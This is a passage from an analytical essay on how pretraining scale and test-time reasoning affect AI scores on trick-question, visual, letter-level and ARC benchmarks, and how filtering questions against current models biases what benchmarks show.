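Chollet and colleagues' two conditions apply together, whereas the rule gives each driver its own tests. On HellaSwag, a model can't check which ending is right, but under the rule the gap can still close if the answers are common knowledge, and it did. This doesn't contradict Chollet and colleagues, who claim only that their conditions are sufficient for reliable automation. They add that gathering knowledge and building verifiers is expensive, specialised work. On their account, some gaps stay open only because closing them costs more than anyone will currently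 pay.

Neither version covers tasks where an answer can't be checked and nobody has written down the right one. Trick questions, everyday questions about pictures, and questions about the letters in a word nearly fit this description.

### Trick questions

In early 2026, 53 AI models were asked whether you should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away if you want to wash your car. TechRider's *Testul de logică care a pus în încurcătură 53 de modele AI* reports that 42 of them recommended walking, usually on the grounds that 50 metres is a short distance and walking saves fuel. The models surely had the knowledge that the car has to be at the car wash, but they gave the advice that usually follows a question about a short trip.

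One question asked once is weak evidence, and the 11 models that passed don't clearly favour either pretraining scale or test-time reasoning as the explanation. They include GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, but also Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small older model. Perplexity's two Sonar models passed for a bad reason. They argued that driving might pollute less than walking because walking burns calories and producing food uses energy.

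SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* describes a larger set of such questions, about space, time, social situations and misleading wording. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* page, the set has 213 questions with six options each, so guessing would score about 17%. Testers run each model five times and average the scores. Nine people without special expertise scored 83.7%.

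SimpleBench's leaderboard from November 2025 includes several pairs of related models. The table groups them by the main thing that changed.

| Main change | Models | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | GPT-4o mini to GPT-4o | 10.7 | 17.8 |
| Size | GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 | 17.8 | 34.5 |
| Training to reason | DeepSeek V3 to R1 | 18.9 | 30.9 |
| Training to reason | Gemini 2.0 Flash to Flash Thinking | 18.9 | 30.7 |
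| Training to reason | Kimi K2 to K2 Thinking | 26.3 | 39.6 |
| Thinking mode, same model | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, off to on | 44.9 | 46.4 |
| Reasoning effort, same model | o1, medium to high | 36.7 | 40.1 |

GPT-4o mini scored below the guessing rate, as expected when the wording pulls a model towards a wrong option. GPT-4.5 nearly doubled GPT-4o's score. The same extra pretraining added at most about five points on ARC-AGI-1, so scale helped a good deal more here.

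Training a model to reason added about 12 points in each of the three pairs. The rule doesn't predict this, since a solver has no way to check an answer to a trick question. The gain is also larger than it looks because, according to Epoch AI, the standard prompt already tells models without reasoning training to think step by step. Having the same model think more added only 1.5 points in one case and 3.4 in the other, and either gain could be luck on a test of 213 questions.

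Reasoning training didn't make up for o3-mini's small size on the trick questions, where it scored 22.8% at high effort and GPT-4.5 scored 34.5%. On ARC-AGI-1's grid puzzles, o3-mini scored 34.5% and GPT-4.5 scored 10.3%. This reversal suggests that the two tests measure different abilities. A plausible explanation is that trick questions depend more on a broad sense of how everyday situations go, which larger models absorb from text, while grid puzzles depend more on working through possibilities.

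Even so, pretraining alone left a large gap between models and people on SimpleBench. On the 2025 leaderboard, the best model without reasoning training, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 41.4%, half the human score. Gemini 3 Pro led with 76.4%.

The latest SimpleBench scores are about level with people's. Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), a software vendor's page, lists 86.6% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 86.5% for GPT-6 Astra Pro on 8 September 2026, both marked as unverified. SimpleBench's own page puts people ahead of every model it tested, with Claude Fable the closest at 81.9%, 1.8 points behind. That comparison may predate the newer scores, since Tabbit gives the same 81.9% for the older Claude Fable 5.

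Whether models have caught up with people on this test depends on a very rough human baseline. The nine people answered 25 questions each, and with only 225 answers, their average has a standard error of about 2.5 points even if we ignore differences between people. A lead of 2.9 points over them or a deficit of 1.8 is therefore weak evidence of a real difference. Tabbit also lists Gemini 3.8 Flash at 82.4%. Flash is Google's smaller, cheaper line, so a model no longer needs to be among the largest to match those nine people.

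### Pictures

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models from several companies on 544 elementary prompts, some with images. In one image, the model has to count the foreground coffee mugs that have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to list the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

Kelly and colleagues grouped the prompts into families of four closely related versions to measure reliability. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single attempt, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed on every attempt across a whole family. Among the 12 models that the researchers highlight, that stricter score ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%, though all 12 scored at least 98.5% when one success in four attempts was enough. So even the least reliable of them could find nearly all the answers, but not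 consistently.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. That share depends partly on how many of the prompts involve pictures, so it doesn't by itself show that visual questions are harder. Extra reasoning at test time helped far less on visual questions than on text and symbolic ones, which is more informative than the 73% share.

One likely reason is that a model converts a picture into numbers before it starts to reason. If the conversion loses the steam above a mug, later reasoning can't recover it. Reasoning also can't supply obscure facts that training left out, but here the missing information was in the prompt and the model failed to take it in.

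*Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (Elorian, 2026) gives examples of failures that more attempts wouldn't fix. Elorian, an AI company, built the HSS questions with Scale AI to test what people grasp from a scene without effort. One photograph shows a long shelf of law journals, and the question is whether two more white books would fit. They would fit in the existing gaps, but GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 all answered on all three attempts that there was too little space. All three models also said that the chains in a picture of horses pulling a plough were slack, when they were taut.

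Voting can't correct errors like these, because three models from three companies made the same mistake every time. Elorian chose these examples to showcase the test, so they don't indicate how often such failures occur, but they do show that some are systematic.

The rule offers little help with pictures, because the answer is in the picture, so recall doesn't help much, and there is usually no way to check it. Pretraining on more images or encoding them better might improve perception, but more text alone seems unlikely to. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports that frontier models made significant progress on the exam in the six months before its launch in November 2026, but doesn't explain how.

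We also can't say how far the best models are from people. Kelly and colleagues chose tasks that a majority of people can complete, which is a much weaker standard than requiring a human score near 100%.

### Letters

A model receives text as tokens, which often contain several letters, so it never sees a word's spelling directly and must have learned how each token is spelled. In *SyntaxBench*, Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models of 2 to 32 billion parameters on six tasks that involve individual characters. Edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one string into another. The table shows the percentage of exactly right answers with four solved examples in the prompt. The Qwen3.5 models all ran with thinking off.

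| Task | Qwen3.5, 2 billion | Qwen3.5, 9 billion | Qwen3.5, 27 billion | Qwen3.6, 27 billion, thinking off | Qwen3.6, 27 billion, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count the characters in a string | 69.8 | 88.0 | 95.8 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| Say whether a letter occurs in it | 82.8 | 96.1 | 98.9 | 98.1 | 99.0 |
| Pick the longest string | 48.0 | 81.8 | 96.3 | 97.5 | 96.5 |
| Recognise a palindrome | 83.4 | 93.6 | 93.2 | 95.2 | 88.6 |
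| Work out the edit distance | 26.0 | 39.8 | 43.0 | 32.8 | 29.8 |
| Extract text by character position | – | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The Qwen3.5 columns are the closest recent equivalent to the eight sizes of GPT-3. On the first three tasks, size alone brought scores close to 100%. Of the gaps considered here, pretraining alone is most likely to close the one on short questions about letters. This fits the rule if we count spelling as widely written knowledge. Larni and colleagues tested no people, but literate adults would presumably make few mistakes on single words.

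The mistakes support the idea that tokens hide the letters. Random strings such as "xqfb" were often easier for the models than English words of the same length. Larni and colleagues found a clear difference in 25 comparisons, and random strings were easier in 23 of them. The tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, breaks random strings into smaller pieces, with about 1.9 characters per token compared with 3.2 for English. If the models had struggled because the strings were unfamiliar, random strings would have been harder.

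Thinking helped with the hardest words. When an English word took up six or more tokens, models counted its letters correctly 46.2% of the time with thinking off and 75% with it on. For single-token words, the figures were 97.7% and 100%. Words with more tokens are also longer, so some of the drop in accuracy comes from having more letters to count.

Elsewhere, turning thinking on made little difference or lowered scores. Qwen3.6 recognised 91% of real palindromes with thinking off but 77% with it on. Gemma4, an open model from Google, got identical scores in both modes on four of the six tasks. Turning thinking on may have hardly changed what Gemma4 wrote on such short questions.

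Neither pretraining scale nor test-time reasoning explains the edit-distance results. GPT-OSS-20B, which Larni and colleagues ran only with thinking on, scored 89.0%. No other model scored above 43%, though several were larger and also reasoned before answering. Something in how OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-20B must account for most of the difference, but the comparison doesn't show what.

On the last task, a model receives a document of 200 to 500 words and two character positions, and must return the text between them. The best score was 6.75%. Larni and colleagues conclude that scale alone isn't enough, and they are clearly right for models up to 27 billion parameters. But the test is hardly easy for people, because the Wikipedia extracts average 2,128 characters and few people would count through one accurately by hand.

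The output limit may also have mattered, since the models could write at most 8,192 tokens with thinking on. If a model uses about three tokens to number each character, counting to the end of an average extract takes about 6,400 tokens. Counting through an average document made of random strings, which has 3,593 characters, would exceed the limit. A model that could run code would need only one line of code, so whether this gap stays open depends mostly on whether testers allow tools.

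### The argument over scaling

In ARC Prize's mid-2025 comparison of reasoning systems, Mike Knoop, who founded ARC Prize with Chollet, wrote that o3-preview "marked the end of AGI scaling exclusively through pre-training". The most useful evidence in that comparison comes from two models that each cost about one cent per puzzle. Grok 3 Mini, a small reasoning model, scored 16.5% on ARC-AGI-1 at its low setting, while Grok 3, a much larger model without reasoning, scored 5.5%.

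Knoop wrote "exclusively", so his claim would be true even if pretraining still helped a great deal in combination with other methods. It has held up on the ARC puzzles, because no model has closed any version of the test by pretraining alone. His other conclusion in the same article has held up less well. He called ARC-AGI-2 "completely unsolved" and took the failure of every major laboratory's system as a sign that the field needed new ideas. About a year later, two companies had models above 90%. They may have found new ideas in the meantime, but they haven't published enough for anyone to tell.

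OpenAI, which tops the ARC-AGI-3 table, credited GPT-6 Astra in its September 2026 launch announcement to years of research and heavy investment in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment (making models act as people intend). OpenAI didn't say how much each contributed, so the announcement can't show that pretraining would have achieved much without the rest. GPT-4.5 is better evidence, since it beat GPT-4o on facts, coding and SimpleBench without reasoning training.

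The two sides disagree more about whether further pretraining is worth its cost than about whether it still works. Pretraining can keep improving models even when a laboratory has good reason to spend its next dollar elsewhere, as OpenAI did with GPT-5, according to Epoch AI.

Other critics expect test-time compute to become too expensive. Knoop himself warned that developers can "buy" accuracy. Laboratories were combining longer chains of thought, methods for recombining them, and votes over many samples, and accuracy rose while efficiency fell sharply. The philosopher Toby Ord objected that o3-preview wrote about 43 million words per puzzle in its expensive run, roughly the length of the Encyclopaedia Britannica. The trend at the time supported him, since that run gained about 1.6 points for every doubling of computation. At that rate, the remaining 12.5 points would have needed nearly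 eight more doublings, raising ARC Prize's price of $4,560 per puzzle to about $1 million.

Nobody had to pay that price, because within a year a later OpenAI system matched the score for about $12 a puzzle. The pessimists were right about the cost of running a fixed model with more compute, but wrong to the extent that they assumed the model would stay fixed. The savings came from better models, so they will continue only as long as training keeps improving. If it stalls, developers will have to pay the old rate for further gains in accuracy.

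### Tests that select for failure

The rule also depends on which tests exist, and test designers look for questions that current models fail. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) is the clearest case, although it tests expert knowledge and is not easy for people. Academics wrote its 2,500 questions, and the organisers rejected any that leading models could answer. University of Sydney (2026) attributes the very low first scores, 2.7% for GPT-4o and 8% for o1, to this filter. By September 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis had measured 59.1% for Claude Fable 5.1, according to Tabbit.

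Part of the rise in scores on a filtered test can happen without any improvement in the models. Suppose a model gets half the questions in a pool right nine times out of ten and the other half right one time in ten. It scores 50% on the whole pool. If every question it answers correctly on one attempt is removed, nine-tenths of the remaining questions come from the hard half, and the model scores only 18% on a second attempt. Another model with the same overall ability, but with its strengths and weaknesses on unrelated questions, would still score 50% and so would seem 32 points better.

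HellaSwag filtered its questions against BERT, which probably explains part of RoBERTa's jump nine weeks later. Kelly and colleagues used a much lighter filter. They kept a question if any of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts, so one wrong answer out of 20 was enough. They also wanted questions on which a failure would look absurd, and they began by collecting widely shared social-media posts about AI mistakes. The exam is therefore a good guide to where models make absurd mistakes, but it doesn't show how often they fail at easy tasks in general.

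Test designers filter out questions that current models can answer, so it is risky to conclude that pretraining can't close the remaining gaps. By 2026, they were filtering against models with a great deal of both pretraining and reasoning training, and new tests left out any weakness that either had already removed. The remaining questions will look resistant to both, even if the next model can answer them. Google plans to keep adding such questions, and its launch competition invites the public to submit everyday questions that today's models still get wrong.

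Resistance to pretraining doesn't always last. HellaSwag's makers expected their test to hold out for a very long time, but pretraining closed the gap in less than four years. ARC-AGI-1 resisted for longer, perhaps because Chollet designed it to resist pretraining in general instead of one model. He tried to write puzzles that nobody could prepare for, and pretraining is a form of preparation. ARC-AGI-1's record is therefore good evidence that his design worked, but weaker evidence about tests that weren't designed with pretraining in mind.

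The rule also rests on only four commonsense sets and three versions of ARC-AGI, and most of the scores come from the same few companies' models. Several results don't fit it. Fine-tuning, which the rule leaves out, raised WinoGrande scores at least as much as size did. SimpleQA is a test of pure recall, yet thinking doubled GPT-5's score on it. With the right harness, GPT-6 Astra did almost as well on ARC-AGI-3 with reasoning off as with it on.

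The phrase "in one step" is another weakness, because the number of steps depends on the solver. A person can see how many letters a short word has in a single glance, but a model has to recall how each token is spelled and then add up the letters. Someone who applied the rule before seeing any scores could reasonably have classified letter counting as one step or as several. To make real predictions, the rule would need a way to count steps that doesn't depend on which models have already passed.

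Finally, models change in too many ways at once for most comparisons to isolate the cause of an improvement. On SimpleBench, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 27.5% and the October 2024 version scored 41.4%, though neither was a reasoning model. Two versions of DeepSeek V3 with the same number of parameters scored 18.9% and 27.2%. The changes between versions added 8 to 14 points, about as much as training a model to reason and not much less than the gain from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5.
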